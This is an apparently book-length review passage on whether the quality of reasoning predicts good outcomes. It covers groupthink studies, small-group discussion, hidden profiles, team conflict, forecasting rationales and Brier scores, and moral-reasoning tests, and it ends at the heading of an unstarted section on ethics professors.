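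Researchers have tried several ways to make the coding stricter. Thomas Hensley and Glen Griffin studied Kent State University's decision to build a gymnasium annex on the site of an informal memorial to the students killed there in 1970. They required at least two examples of each symptom, never used the same example for two symptoms, and dropped evidence from any source whose accuracy another source disputed. Esser and a colleague studied the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. They counted the evidence for and against groupthink in the accident report, and found twice as much for it as against it. Such rules make it harder to pick only the evidence that fits. But they can't remove the bias in the reports and histories the researchers relied on, because the people who wrote those already knew how the decisions had turned out.

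Most studies of groupthink begin with a disaster or a scandal, such as Pearl Harbor, Watergate or Challenger. They can show that careless deliberation often came before such failures, but not how often careless deliberation ends well. Herek and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing crises with different outcomes.

### Thirty-one more decisions

In *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), the political scientists Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow first went back to the nineteen crises to find out what had come before the errors. They identified five conditions: no tradition of impartial leadership, no tradition of methodical procedures, an inflated view of the group, closed minds, and pressure towards uniformity. The first two are useful for prediction because an observer can check them before a crisis begins, for example by finding out whether a president usually announces a preference before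 the advisers have spoken.

Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, then examined 31 new cases from 1975 to 1993. These all came after the last of the nineteen crises, so errors in the record of the missile crisis could not affect the result. Twenty-one foreign policy experts rated each decision's effect on national interests and on international conflict. Schafer and Crichlow defined three kinds of process factor and coded them from case studies: the situation, including stress and lack of time; the structure of the group; and how the group processed information.

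Structure and information processing each predicted both outcomes. The situation had very little effect on the outcomes or on how well groups processed information. This is some evidence against the explanation that the link exists mainly because desperate crises cause both hurried meetings and bad results. If they did, stress and time pressure should have predicted both. But crises can also be hard in ways unrelated to stress or deadlines. For example, if a president has no good options, advisers may search less and the result will be poor anyway.

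The second study makes the link between careful process and good foreign policy more believable, but hindsight is still a problem because the coders again worked from accounts by people who knew the outcome. Thirty-one cases are also few for a regression with several process factors, especially when groups with an impartial leader tend to have methodical procedures too.

In a later book, *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, Schafer and Crichlow extended the analysis to 39 cases from nine administrations and included leaders' personalities. A review in American Diplomacy, *group thinking* (2010), praised the exhaustive statistics but complained that Schafer and Crichlow were reluctant to give up their model where the results did not support it.

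Tetlock and colleagues had also found that structure matters. In their ten historical cases, faults in a group's structure and procedures were strongly linked to pressure for agreement, and through it to defective decision making. Cohesion, meaning how attached members are to the group, was only weakly linked to that pressure. Cohesive groups were therefore not especially prone to groupthink, although Janis had expected them to be. Esser reports that the jury in the trial of the car maker John DeLorean met most of the conditions for groupthink but showed none of its symptoms. Researchers who studied the jury attributed the absence of symptoms mainly to its methodical procedure.

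### What small groups talk about

Small groups allow a better test, because researchers can record the discussion and have some people code it and others judge the decision. The communication scholars Dennis Gouran and Randy Hirokawa developed the best-known account of what the coders should look for, called functional theory. According to the theory, a group has to use its discussion to analyse the problem, decide what a good solution would achieve, produce alternatives, and evaluate the positive and negative consequences of each.

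A council discussing Mill Street could fail at any of these jobs. It might blame speeding when the real danger is that drivers can't see children between the vans. It might forget that the shops have to survive, consider only full closure, or never ask where the cars would go. In Hirokawa's version of the theory, the way members talk about such matters shapes how they think about them, which determines the quality of the choice.

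Hirokawa compared groups that had made good decisions with groups that had made bad ones. According to the summary in *Small-Group Interaction among Professional Librarians* (Tower, 1997), members of the good groups tested one another's opinions and compared the options with criteria for a good decision. Both kinds of group based their choices on premises, but the good groups' premises followed from facts they had about each option, while the bad groups' premises had little basis in fact. The DQI does not measure whether premises are based on facts.

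Tower tested the theory on ten groups of four librarians. Each group had thirty minutes to design a programme for training library staff in new technology. Three judges rated the programmes from 1 to 7 for appropriateness, workability, completeness and timeliness. Tower then coded what each remark contributed to the discussion, without knowing the judges' ratings. Four groups scored above the average and six below it. The figures that Tower reports for the 2,002 remarks give these shares:

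| Purpose of the remark | Four better groups | Six weaker groups |
|---|---|---|
| Settling procedure | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Analysing the problem | 17.5% | 25.8% |
| Setting criteria | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Producing alternatives | 62.3% | 50.3% |
| Evaluating alternatives | 14.8% | 18.1% |
| Other | 1.1% | 2.6% |

Tower concludes that careful discussion improves decisions and that producing alternatives helps most. The table supports the second point better than the first, because the better groups spent a smaller share of their talk analysing the problem and evaluating alternatives, which are both supposed to help. One possible explanation is that counting remarks measures the amount of analysis but not its quality, and a group that understands the problem at once needs few remarks to analyse it. Another is that the judges gave marks for completeness, so a group with more ideas could score higher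 simply because its plan contained more.

The differences are also small and uncertain. Tower describes the overall relation as weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.145 (the measure runs from 0, for no relation, to 1). The test treated the remarks as independent, although they came from only ten discussions. When Tower correlated the share of each kind of remark with the groups' scores, only talk about procedure had a significant correlation, and it was negative. Tower ran six such tests at the 10% level, so there was close to an even chance that at least one would be significant by luck. The outcome measure was also poor. Two of the judges' scores correlated at 0.67, but neither judge's scores correlated above 0.30 with the third's.

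The negative result for procedure is compatible with the evidence from foreign policy, where methodical procedures helped, because the two studies measured different things. Presidents who already have a methodical procedure do not have to invent one during a crisis, whereas librarians who spend part of their half hour arguing about how to proceed have less time for the training programme.

### Facts that only one person knows

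Counting remarks also doesn't show whether a remark tells the group anything new. Psychologists study this with a task called a hidden profile. They give each member some of the facts, chosen so that everyone starts out preferring the wrong option and the group can find the best one only if members share the facts that only they know.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have to hire either Dora or Emil as a crossing warden for Mill Street, and that all the facts in the table are equally important.

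| Fact | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emil lives beside the school | knows | knows | knows |
| Emil has done the job before | knows | knows | knows |
| Dora has first-aid training | knows | – | – |
| Dora is free in the mornings and afternoons | – | knows | – |
| Dora knows sign language, which a deaf pupil uses | – | – | knows |

Each of the three knows the same two facts in Emil's favour and a different one in Dora's, so each prefers Emil. Together they know three facts in Dora's favour and two in Emil's, so they should hire Dora. If only two of them share what they know, the applicants are tied, so the group has to hear from all three.

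The facts that everyone knows have more chances to come up. If each member mentions any given fact with probability p, independently of the others, then a fact that n members know comes up with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.4, each fact about Emil has a 78% chance of coming up, and each fact about Dora has a 40% chance. The chance that all three facts about Dora come up is 0.4³, or about 6%. Even if members mention 70% of what they know, that chance rises to only 34%. The same arithmetic applies to a group of AI models that start with different information.

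A coder could still give the discussion high marks. Ana might say that Emil has done the job before and would therefore know how to handle impatient drivers, which is a complete reason. Ben might praise her point and add that Emil lives close enough to arrive on time in the snow. They hire the wrong person even though they are respectful, justify their claims and care about the children.

*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) is a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 72 studies covering 4,795 groups. It distinguishes two things that researchers had called information sharing. Uniqueness is how much a group discusses facts that not everyone had at the start. Openness is how broadly and freely members communicate, regardless of who knew the facts to begin with. The table shows the average correlation of each with several outcomes, corrected for unreliable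 measurement, and the number of studies.

| Outcome | Sharing unique facts | General openness |
|---|---|---|
| Performance, all measures | 0.50 (25) | 0.32 (19) |
| Decision effectiveness, such as correctness | 0.47 (21) | 0.35 (11) |
| Ratings of performance | 0.49 (2) | 0.48 (2) |
| Objective measures, such as profits | 0.24 (2) | 0.22 (6) |
| Cohesion | 0.11 (6) | 0.31 (5) |

Sharing unique facts predicted performance better than openness did, while openness was the better predictor of cohesion. Talking freely can therefore improve how well group members get along more than it improves their decision. Ratings of how open a discussion sounds will partly reflect both cohesion and performance.

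A correlation of 0.50 is high for research on groups, but the results varied widely between studies. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch estimate that in most settings the true value lies between 0.18 and 0.82. For objective measures, such as profitability, market growth and scores in computer simulations, the correlation was only 0.21 across both kinds of sharing, or about 4% of the variation in performance. We would expect a weaker correlation here because profits depend on many things besides the quality of a team's discussions, and because most of the studies behind this figure measured openness. But the higher figures for ratings may partly reflect a rater's general impression of a team.

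Some of the difference between 0.50 and 0.32 may come from the methods. Researchers who study unique facts tend to run experiments with groups of strangers, where they can control who knows what. Those who study openness rely more on questionnaires that ask members of existing teams to recall their discussions. Members who know their team did well may remember it as more open than it was. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch point out that the true link with openness would then be even weaker.

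Groups also share less information when they need it more. They spent much more of their discussion on facts everyone already had than on facts only one member had, with a correlation of 0.69 where equal attention would give about zero. They shared more when members were similar to one another (0.22) and when more of them could have found the right answer alone (0.52). A committee of specialists from different fields has the most to gain from pooling knowledge, but these results suggest it will share less than a committee of people with the same training.

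Groups shared more information when their discussion was structured, meaning that researchers told them to share or gave them a format that ensured everyone took part (0.41). Sharing unique facts also predicted performance better in structured discussions (0.46) than in free ones (0.34). These results fit the evidence on methodical procedures in government, and they come largely from experiments, where the coder's knowledge of history can't explain them.

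It would be hard to use this finding to score real debates. In an experiment, the researcher hands out the facts, so they can tell from the recording which ones reached the group. For a cabinet meeting, researchers would have to ask each member privately beforehand what they knew, because a transcript wouldn't show it. If the defence minister mentioned a fuel shortage, for example, the transcript wouldn't show whether the others already knew about it, and it would omit any facts that nobody mentioned.

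### Quarrels and disagreements

Respect is a large part of the DQI, and research on conflict at work gives indirect evidence on whether respectful groups decide better. Researchers distinguish relationship conflict, which is personal friction, from task conflict, which is disagreement about the content and goals of the work. Many expected task conflict to help because it brings out different information and keeps a group from agreeing too soon.

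*Task versus relationship conflict, team performance, and team member satisfaction* (De Dreu and Weingart, 2003) found that teams with more task conflict or relationship conflict performed worse. The average correlation between task conflict and performance was −0.23 across 25 studies. In 2012, a larger meta-analysis by Frank de Wit and colleagues put it at −0.01. The latest update, *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun), covers 268 samples from studies up to January 2023 and also includes conflict over procedure and status.

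| What members clash over | Samples | Average correlation with performance | Range for most situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content and goals of the task | 211 | −0.09 | −0.48 to 0.30 |
| Personal differences | 204 | −0.28 | −0.61 to 0.05 |
| How to carry out the work | 40 | −0.33 | −0.61 to −0.04 |
| Status in the team | 15 | −0.38 | −0.61 to −0.15 |

On average, disagreement about the task has almost no relation to performance, but in some teams it goes with clearly better results and in others with clearly worse ones. Personal friction is more consistently harmful. Disagreement about the task did more harm in samples where it was closely correlated with personal friction, perhaps because members took criticism of their ideas as criticism of themselves. This gives some support for scoring respect separately from disagreement, as the DQI does, because a speaker can reject a proposal and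 still be respectful to the person who made it.

The results depended heavily on how researchers measured conflict. Most used a questionnaire by Karen Jehn. Studies that used a later one by Kristin Behfar and colleagues had correlations 0.29 higher, which would be enough to make the average positive. In those studies, task conflict also overlapped much less with relationship conflict. The slightly negative average may therefore come partly from questions that do not separate disagreement from bad feeling.

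All the figures come from team members' reports of their own conflicts, because Yuan and colleagues excluded studies in which outside observers rated the conflict. The figures are not evidence about respect as a coder would rate it from a transcript. When members also rated their own performance, the correlations were more negative by 0.18 for task conflict and 0.17 for relationship conflict. Studies that measured conflict and performance at the same time also found a more negative correlation for task conflict than studies that measured performance later. We would expect both patterns if teams that think they are failing remember more quarrels. Failure can also cause real quarrels, which may explain some of the remaining correlation.

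The quality of a group's decisions matters more here than its overall performance. Yuan and colleagues found that task conflict and relationship conflict were both more harmful to how well a team met its goals than to the quality of its decisions. People who dislike each other may work together badly for months and still make a sensible choice at a meeting. If so, a courtesy score would be a better measure of how well a committee works together than of whether it chose the right policy.

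It remains unclear which types of work suffer most from conflict. De Dreu and Weingart found that conflict did more harm in complex work, including decision making, than in production. Yuan and colleagues found that task conflict did the most harm in production and service work. Their result is newer and based on many more samples, and it gives less reason to fear disagreement in a group whose job is to make decisions.

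### Answers that members can prove

Disagreement is most useful when one side can show that it is right. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin described the conditions for this, which Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch summarise. The group must have enough information to solve the problem, members with the wrong answer must be able to recognise the right one, and members with the right answer must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

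The following puzzle meets all of these conditions. A pen and a notebook cost £5.50 together, and the notebook costs £5 more than the pen. Asked the price of the pen, many people say 50p. A group member who has worked out the answer can point out that if the pen cost 50p, the notebook would cost £5.50 and the two together £6. If the pen costs 25p, the notebook costs £5.25 and the total is right. The other members don't have to trust the speaker, because they can check the sum themselves.

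Argument can make a large difference in such a case. Suppose one person in five solves the puzzle alone. About 67% of groups of five will then contain at least one person with the right answer (1 − 0.8⁵). If that person can always convince the others, all of those groups will get it right. If the members vote without discussion, only about 6% of groups will get it right, because at least three members must already have the answer. Real groups that discuss the puzzle will fall short of 67%, since the member who is right may be shy or explain badly, but they can succeed without starting with a majority.

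In a debate about closing Mill Street, by contrast, Ana can explain why the safety of children should come before the convenience of shops, and Cleo can understand every step and still disagree. Laughlin calls tasks of this kind judgmental, because the group has to reach a consensus without a demonstrably correct answer. Tasks that have such an answer are intellective. Forecasts fall in between, because events will eventually settle them but nobody can prove the answer during the discussion.

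Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch sorted tasks by whether they had a hidden profile and whether they had a demonstrable answer. The correlation between information sharing and performance was 0.53 for tasks with both and 0.36 or 0.37 for the other three kinds. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be smaller than it looks. Information sharing predicted performance on all four kinds of task, so the result may extend to politics. But only nine of the studies in this comparison used judgmental tasks, which have no demonstrable answer.

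Groups were also more likely to neglect facts that only one member knew when nobody could prove an answer. The correlation measuring how much groups favoured shared facts in discussion was 0.86 on hidden profiles without a provable answer (judgmental tasks) and 0.62 on those with one (intellective tasks). Groups notice missing information when they have to solve a problem, but they can stop as soon as everyone is content if they only have to agree.

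The best way for a coder to predict which of two committees chose better is therefore to find out what each member knew beforehand and how much of it reached the others. If the problem has a provable answer, the coder can also check whether anyone proposed the right solution with a proof that the others could follow. For other problems, the range of options a committee considered and its search for information are more promising signs than how politely its members behaved, although the evidence for these signs comes mainly from foreign policy cases in which the coders already knew the result.

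## Does the reasoning behind a forecast predict its accuracy?

Forecasting largely avoids the hindsight that weakens the foreign policy studies. In a forecasting tournament, people estimate the probability of a future event, such as a missile test or a change of prime minister. Many also write a short explanation, called a rationale, before anyone knows the outcome. A formula later scores the forecast.

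Much of the evidence comes from tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. In one that ran from 2011 to 2015, thousands of people forecast hundreds of political and economic events. The organisers called the most accurate participants superforecasters.

### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

BS = (f − o)²,

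where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose Ana says there is an 80% chance that the council will close Mill Street by June. If it does, her score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it doesn't, her score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Someone who says 50% gets 0.25 either way.

Forecasters do best under this rule by stating what they believe. If Ana believes the probability is p but states f, her expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest, and therefore best, when f = p. If she believes the probability is 80%, her expected score is 0.16 if she states 80% and 0.20 if she states 100%.

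A single forecast is still a poor test of a forecaster. Even if 80% is the correct probability, the event will fail to happen one time in five, and Ana will then score 0.64 and look worse than Cleo, who knew nothing and said 50%. Researchers therefore average scores over many questions. They also compare people with others who answered the same questions, because anyone can get a good score by picking easy ones.

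A feature of a forecaster's written reasoning can predict accuracy in two ways. People who often write that way may forecast better on average, which is the evidence an employer needs when choosing between forecasters. Or the same person may be more accurate when the feature appears. A minister deciding how far to trust today's memo from a familiar adviser needs this second kind of evidence. Even a feature that predicts accuracy in both ways might not improve the forecasts of someone who adds it on purpose.

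### How skilled forecasters write

In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (2022), Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues concentrated on two habits. One is the use of a comparison class, a set of similar past cases that shows how often such things happen. For example, a forecaster might note that the council approved three of the last ten proposed road closures and start from 30%, rather than consider only what the mayor is thinking.

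To detect comparison classes, the team trained a simple model on 200 rationales that they had labelled by hand. The model learned to score each rationale from 0 to 1 using words such as "year", "average" and "below". On more than 300 new rationales, its scores correlated at 0.52 with the grades of a researcher who had not seen the scores.

The other habit is a form of integrative complexity, which is scored from 1 to 7 on how far a text recognises several perspectives and relates them to one another. One-sided reasoning gets a 1, a text that develops at least two perspectives gets a 3, and one that explicitly connects them gets 5 or more. Dialectical complexity covers perspectives that conflict, as in "the parents want the closure, but the shops will fight it". Elaborative complexity covers reasons that support each other, as in "the parents want it, and so does the mayor". Karvetski and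 colleagues used an existing program to score all three. They expected the dialectical kind to predict accuracy better, because political forecasters are more often overconfident than underconfident.

They tested both habits on the 2011–2015 tournament and on a 2019 tournament whose forecasters were paid workers from the Mechanical Turk website. The table shows how each feature, averaged over a person's rationales, correlated with that person's accuracy.

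| Feature of the rationales | 2019 (485 forecasters) | 2011–2015 (1,948 yearly records) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Integrative complexity as a whole | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Tentative words, such as "perhaps" | 0.17 | 0.03 |

These effects are small to medium. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. Length explains part of the effects, since longer rationales have more room for comparisons and objections. In 2019, word count correlated at more than 0.70 with both comparison classes and dialectical complexity, and at 0.12 with accuracy. But both measures predicted accuracy significantly better than length did in both tournaments, while elaborative complexity did not in either.

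Forecasters' reports of their own methods were unreliable. In the last year of the older tournament, they ticked a box if they had used a comparison class. Ticking the box correlated with accuracy at only 0.15, compared with 0.33 for the model's assessment of what they had written.

In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) asked how well language alone could identify good forecasters. They used 55,099 forecasts by 2,284 people on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website, and ranked the people by Brier score. The best 500 wrote more, used less emotional language, quoted outside sources more often, wrote more about the past and expressed uncertainty more often. A language model given only the written rationales could tell the best 200 forecasters from the worst 200 with 77% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 65% for the best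 and worst 1,000, which include many people of middling ability.

The model needed very little text. When Zong and colleagues gave it only each person's first rationale, 67 of the 100 people it ranked highest were in the better half of forecasters. Ranking people by the Brier score of their first forecast identified 62, and that score can't be calculated until the outcome is known. Both studies averaged over each person's forecasts, so they are evidence about which people are skilled, not about which of a person's forecasts to believe.

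### The same person, right and wrong

Zong and colleagues also studied 19 financial analysts who had written 16,044 notes with estimates of companies' earnings. They measured each error against the analyst's own average error, which removes differences in skill, and compared the 4,000 most accurate notes with the 4,000 least accurate. In the accurate notes, analysts again wrote more about the past. But they made fewer uncertain statements, whereas the better forecasters on the forecasting website had made more.

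A made-up example shows how both results can be true at once. Ana and Cleo each write one note about an easy company and one about a hard company.

| Note | Share of sentences that express doubt | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, easy company | 40% | 10% |
| Ana, hard company | 60% | 20% |
| Cleo, easy company | 10% | 30% |
| Cleo, hard company | 30% | 40% |

Ana expresses more doubt than Cleo and makes smaller errors, but each of them is less accurate when she expresses more doubt. If a researcher pooled the four notes without checking who wrote them, the correlation between doubt and error would be −0.5. The more doubtful notes would then seem more trustworthy, which would mislead anyone who reads only Ana.

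The reversal is not yet well established. The website and the analysts differ in subject, profession and the comparison made, and any of these differences could have changed the sign. Among the 19 analysts, those who expressed more doubt tended to make smaller errors, but the correlation of −0.24 could easily be chance in such a small group. The within-person result is more secure, although doubt may mainly be a sign that a company is hard to predict.

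The model in *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts* (Kotamraju and Blanco, 2021) did not use the identity of the forecasters. For each day a question was open, it predicted the answer from recent forecasts on the same website. It was right on 78.8% of days with the probabilities alone, 80.8% with the rationales added, and 81.3% with the wording of the question added as well. A simple weighted vote was right on 78.0%.

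The gain was much larger on the hardest quarter of questions, where the vote was right on 29% of days and the full model on 64%. But Kotamraju and Blanco defined hard questions as those on which simple votes failed, so almost any method that made different errors would have looked good on them. A version of the model that read the question but no rationales reached 59%.

They also read 400 rationales from days when the model was wrong. They found no logical argument in 62.5% of the rationales behind wrong forecasts and 47.5% of those behind correct ones. In this sample, forecasts without an argument were therefore more likely to be wrong than forecasts with one. Because the comparison combines rationales from different people, it can't show whether the same person forecasts better when giving an argument.

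### Sixty patterns

Most of these studies count words or let a model find its own patterns, which reveals little about how an argument works. Górska, Lawrence and Reed (2024), in *FORECAST2023*, wrote that nobody had studied the role of reasoning in rationales, and built a collection of rationales with their argument structure marked. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used an LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to grade 55,463 rationales from the 2011–2015 tournament. It scored each rationale from 0 to 2 on sixty patterns, such as statistical reasoning, confirmation bias and reliance on gut feeling. The team then used a statistical model to combine the grades into one score, and tested that score on forecasts they had not used to fit the model.

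The score correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at 0.19 and with a person's accuracy over a season at 0.51, compared with 0.06 and 0.39 for older text-analysis tools. Much of the difference between 0.19 and 0.51 comes from luck, which averages out over a season. The season-level correlation is good evidence that the score identifies skilled forecasters. But the correlation for single forecasts is only indirect evidence about which of a given person's forecasts are more accurate, because it also reflects differences between forecasters. In a separate analysis, the score of the individual rationale predicted a forecast's accuracy slightly better (0.16) than the forecaster's record from the previous season did (0.13), so the text probably holds some information about the particular forecast.

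Causal explanations of why something will happen appeared in 77% of rationales, and statistical reasoning in only 19%. A causal explanation is the kind of complete reason that scores well on the DQI, yet it had a small negative weight in the combined score. Agreement between the rationale and the stated probability had the largest positive weight. For example, a forecaster who described an event as a toss-up and then gave it 95% would lose points. The judge could see the stated probability, so the score is not based on the text alone.

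GPT-4o's training data might also have included the outcomes of events from 2011 to 2015. To check whether this mattered, Karvetski and colleagues applied the same score, without refitting it, to 42,809 rationales about questions settled in summer 2025, after the training data ended. The correlations were 0.16 for forecasts and 0.46 for people, so outcomes in the training data can't explain much of the original result.

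A reader could use the score to discard weak forecasts, but not to pick the best of the rest. When the team sorted the original forecasts into nine equal groups by score, the lowest group's Brier scores were 0.13 worse than the recent crowd's, while the third-lowest group's were only 0.04 worse. Accuracy improved little from there to the top group. A track record, when there is one, predicts accuracy better than the text score does. Accuracy in one season predicted accuracy in the next at 0.70, compared with 0.55 for the text score.

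### Advice that readers like

Most people who receive a forecast judge the explanation themselves. To test how well they do this, the tournament showed some rationales as tips to forecasters on a parallel platform, who rated them from 1 to 5 and could then revise their own forecasts. *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting* (Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues, 2017) found that higher-rated tips led more readers to change their forecasts, with a correlation of 0.45. But the correlation between a tip's rating and whether the changes improved accuracy was 0.01.

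The raters overrated long tips. Length correlated at 0.59 with ratings but at 0.02 with improvement. They also overrated tips that included news articles, quotations, numbers, remarks in parentheses, or discussion of oil prices and production. Readers revised their forecasts in response to tips with dates, but the dates didn't make those forecasts more accurate. The tips that helped contained more negative words, such as "no" and "unlikely", and more contrasting words, such as "though" and "whereas". This resembles the result for dialectical complexity, although here the accuracy is the reader's, not the writer's.

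The true correlation may be somewhat higher than 0.01, because the measure of improvement was noisy. Many tips led to only one revision, which Schwartz and colleagues recorded only as better or worse. For 500 tips with more than three revisions each, however, predictions from a model given the content correlated with improvement at 0.21.

Karvetski and colleagues tested whether high ratings went to accurate writers, using tips from the same tournament. For single forecasts, the ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.07 and the LLM's score at 0.23. Raters gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, which was the strongest sign of inaccuracy in the data. However, the LLM had an advantage because it could see the stated probability and the raters could not. In the 2025 data, human ratings of helpfulness predicted accuracy on single forecasts slightly better than the LLM's score did (0.19 against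 0.16), but they were worse at identifying skilled people (0.33 against 0.46) and were still higher for longer text.

### When whole crowds are wrong

Features of a crowd's discussion can also help predict how far off its forecast will be. *When Crowds Fail* tested this with data from a community forecasting site. A model with 14 variables explained 28.6% of the variance in accuracy on data held back for testing, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53.

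Crowds made larger errors when they posted many comments per prediction, used exclamation marks or wrote informally, with profanity, religious references and fillers such as "um". Their errors were slightly smaller when their language was anxious or detached. These features describe a crowd's conversation, so they don't identify skilled people or a person's better forecasts. The features linked to larger errors may not have caused them, because a surprising or emotional event could lead to both exclamation marks and errors.

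### Teaching people to reason better

Experiments can better show whether a way of reasoning causes accuracy. In the 2011–2015 tournament, the organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to a short training in probability and some to teams. In the last year they also put some under process accountability, judging them on how well their rationales followed the training guidelines instead of on their accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues estimated in 2022 how much each condition affected accuracy and the text scores of the rationales. The text scores in the table are adjusted for length. The organisers chose the superforecasters for their past accuracy, so that row does not show the effect of a random assignment.

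| Condition | Accuracy (standard deviations) | Words per rationale | Comparison-class score (0 to 1) | Dialectical complexity (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | +0.09 | +16 | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| Working in a team | +0.18 | +9 | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| Superforecasters | +0.23 | +26 | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Process accountability | +0.04 | +21 | +0.02 | +0.02 |

Comparison-class scores rose by the same small amount in every row, while the gains in accuracy differed almost sixfold. Dialectical complexity generally rose more where accuracy rose more, so weighing conflicting views may be part of what helped. But teammates also supply facts that a forecaster lacked, and those facts could improve the forecast while the teammates' objections only add counterarguments to the written rationale. The groups were also no longer fully random, because the analysis included only people who had written at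 least ten rationales. About 200 people began in each condition in the first year, but no group in the analysis from that year has more than 26.

Process accountability, in which forecasters know that graders will read their reasoning, comes closest to asking people to add the features on purpose. Forecasters under this rule wrote more, with little or no benefit to their forecasts. In the last year, trained teams under the rule wrote 73 words per rationale, against 54 for other trained teams, but their average accuracy was 0.18, against 0.21. Trained individuals under the rule wrote 62 words per rationale, against 46 for other trained individuals, and were equally accurate.

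The 2026 study also compared 214 trained newcomers with 199 untrained ones from the training experiment. Training increased statistical reasoning and the use of facts, even after adjusting for length, but it had no statistically significant effect on accuracy in this sample. In one season, the trained newcomers did better by about a third of a standard deviation, but the group was too small to distinguish that difference from chance.

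Accuracy improved in some of these experiments, but none shows that the change in reasoning was the cause. Karvetski and colleagues also point out that forecasters may write a rationale to justify a number they have already chosen. They suggest training people in a specific technique, such as statistical reasoning, and measuring the effect on their rationales and their accuracy.

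## Do people who reason better about morality behave better?

Psychologists have compared how people argue about right and wrong with what they do, although moral choices have no equivalent of the Brier score. These comparisons are the closest human parallel to judging a model's alignment from its reasoning trace, because in both cases someone grades a text to predict behavior.

### Heinz and the druggist

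In the 1950s the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg began interviewing people about moral dilemmas. In the best known, a man named Heinz has a wife who is dying of cancer. A druggist has discovered a drug that might save her, and charges ten times what it costs to make. Heinz can raise only half the price, and the druggist won't lower it or let him pay later. Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked people whether Heinz should have done that, and why.

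Kohlberg sorted the reasons into six stages, two at each of three levels. At the lowest level, people appeal to their own needs and interests. At the middle level, they appeal to other people's expectations or the law. At the highest level, they appeal to principles they would use to judge the law itself. The answers below are invented.

| Answer | Choice | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Heinz needs his wife to run the house, and a judge would probably let him off lightly. | Steal | 2 |
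| The drug might not work, and Heinz can always marry again. | Don't steal | 2 |
| People accept property laws because the laws protect everyone, and nobody would accept them at the price of a life. | Steal | 5 |

The first two answers are scored at the same stage although they recommend opposite actions. The first and third recommend the same action but are scored three stages apart. The interview also doesn't measure whether the speaker would actually break into the shop, or would have noticed a moral problem if an interviewer hadn't pointed it out.

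Interviews are slow to score, so James Rest, another American psychologist, turned the method into a questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test. Respondents read a dilemma and twelve considerations that might bear on it, then rank the four most important. The first choice earns 4 points, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1. The main score is the percentage of points that go to considerations from the highest level. Someone whose first and third choices are from that level gets 6 of the 10 points for that dilemma, or 60%. A few considerations sound lofty but mean nothing, to catch people who choose items for how they sound.

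The test measures which reasons people recognise as good, including reasons they may not be able to produce themselves. This seems to matter for prediction. *Effectiveness of Moral Developmental Interventions for Youth Engaged in Delinquent Behavior* (Heynen, Hoogsteder and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which interviews were more strongly related to delinquency than questionnaires were.

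High scores partly reflect schooling. *Conceptualizing and measuring social and emotional learning*, a meta-analysis of 43 studies that used Rest's test, found that moral reasoning correlated with academic achievement (an effect size of 0.24) but had practically no relation to personality or religiosity. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, a review, reports that gifted adolescents repeatedly outscored their peers. If good students also get into less trouble, the scores will correlate with good conduct even if moral reasoning doesn't cause it.

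A single stage may also be too simple to describe how a person reasons. Kaplan (2026) argues in *Dynamic complexity of moral motivation* that several stages operate in the same person at once, and reports that the mixture varied with the moral problem. For example, someone may reason at stage 5 about the Heinz dilemma and at stage 2 about their own taxes.

### A hundred and fifty-one studies

*Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (Blasi, 1980) reviewed the research on moral reasoning and delinquency, honesty, altruism, conformity and other behaviour. In ten of the fifteen selected studies of delinquency, young offenders reasoned at a lower stage than others. Blasi concluded that the evidence as a whole seemed to support a link between reasoning and action, though with qualifications in each area.

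Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo (2015), in *Moral Reasoning and Personal Behavior*, added newer research to Blasi's collection and analysed 151 studies spanning 71 years. Moral development was related to every kind of behaviour they examined. The correlations were above 0.20 for altruism, resistance to conformity and real-life behaviour, and lower for honesty. Neither the participants' demographics nor the studies' methods changed the association.

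To put a correlation of 0.20 in plain terms, take two people at random and predict that the one who reasons better will behave better. If both measures follow a bell curve, the prediction is right with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π,

which is 56% for r = 0.20. A coin would be right 50% of the time. Even if the two are three standard deviations apart in their reasoning, as one of the best and one of the worst in a school class might be, the prediction is right only about 67% of the time.

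Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo call the effect medium rather than low, and conclude that promoting moral reasoning is a sound way to improve behaviour. Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, call it small because moral judgment explains at most 10% of the variation in behaviour. They also note that the average correlation in social psychology is about 0.21, so moral reasoning is an ordinary predictor for the field. It is far too weak a predictor for deciding whom to trust with valuables, especially as the link is weakest for honesty.

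### The conduct of ethics professors

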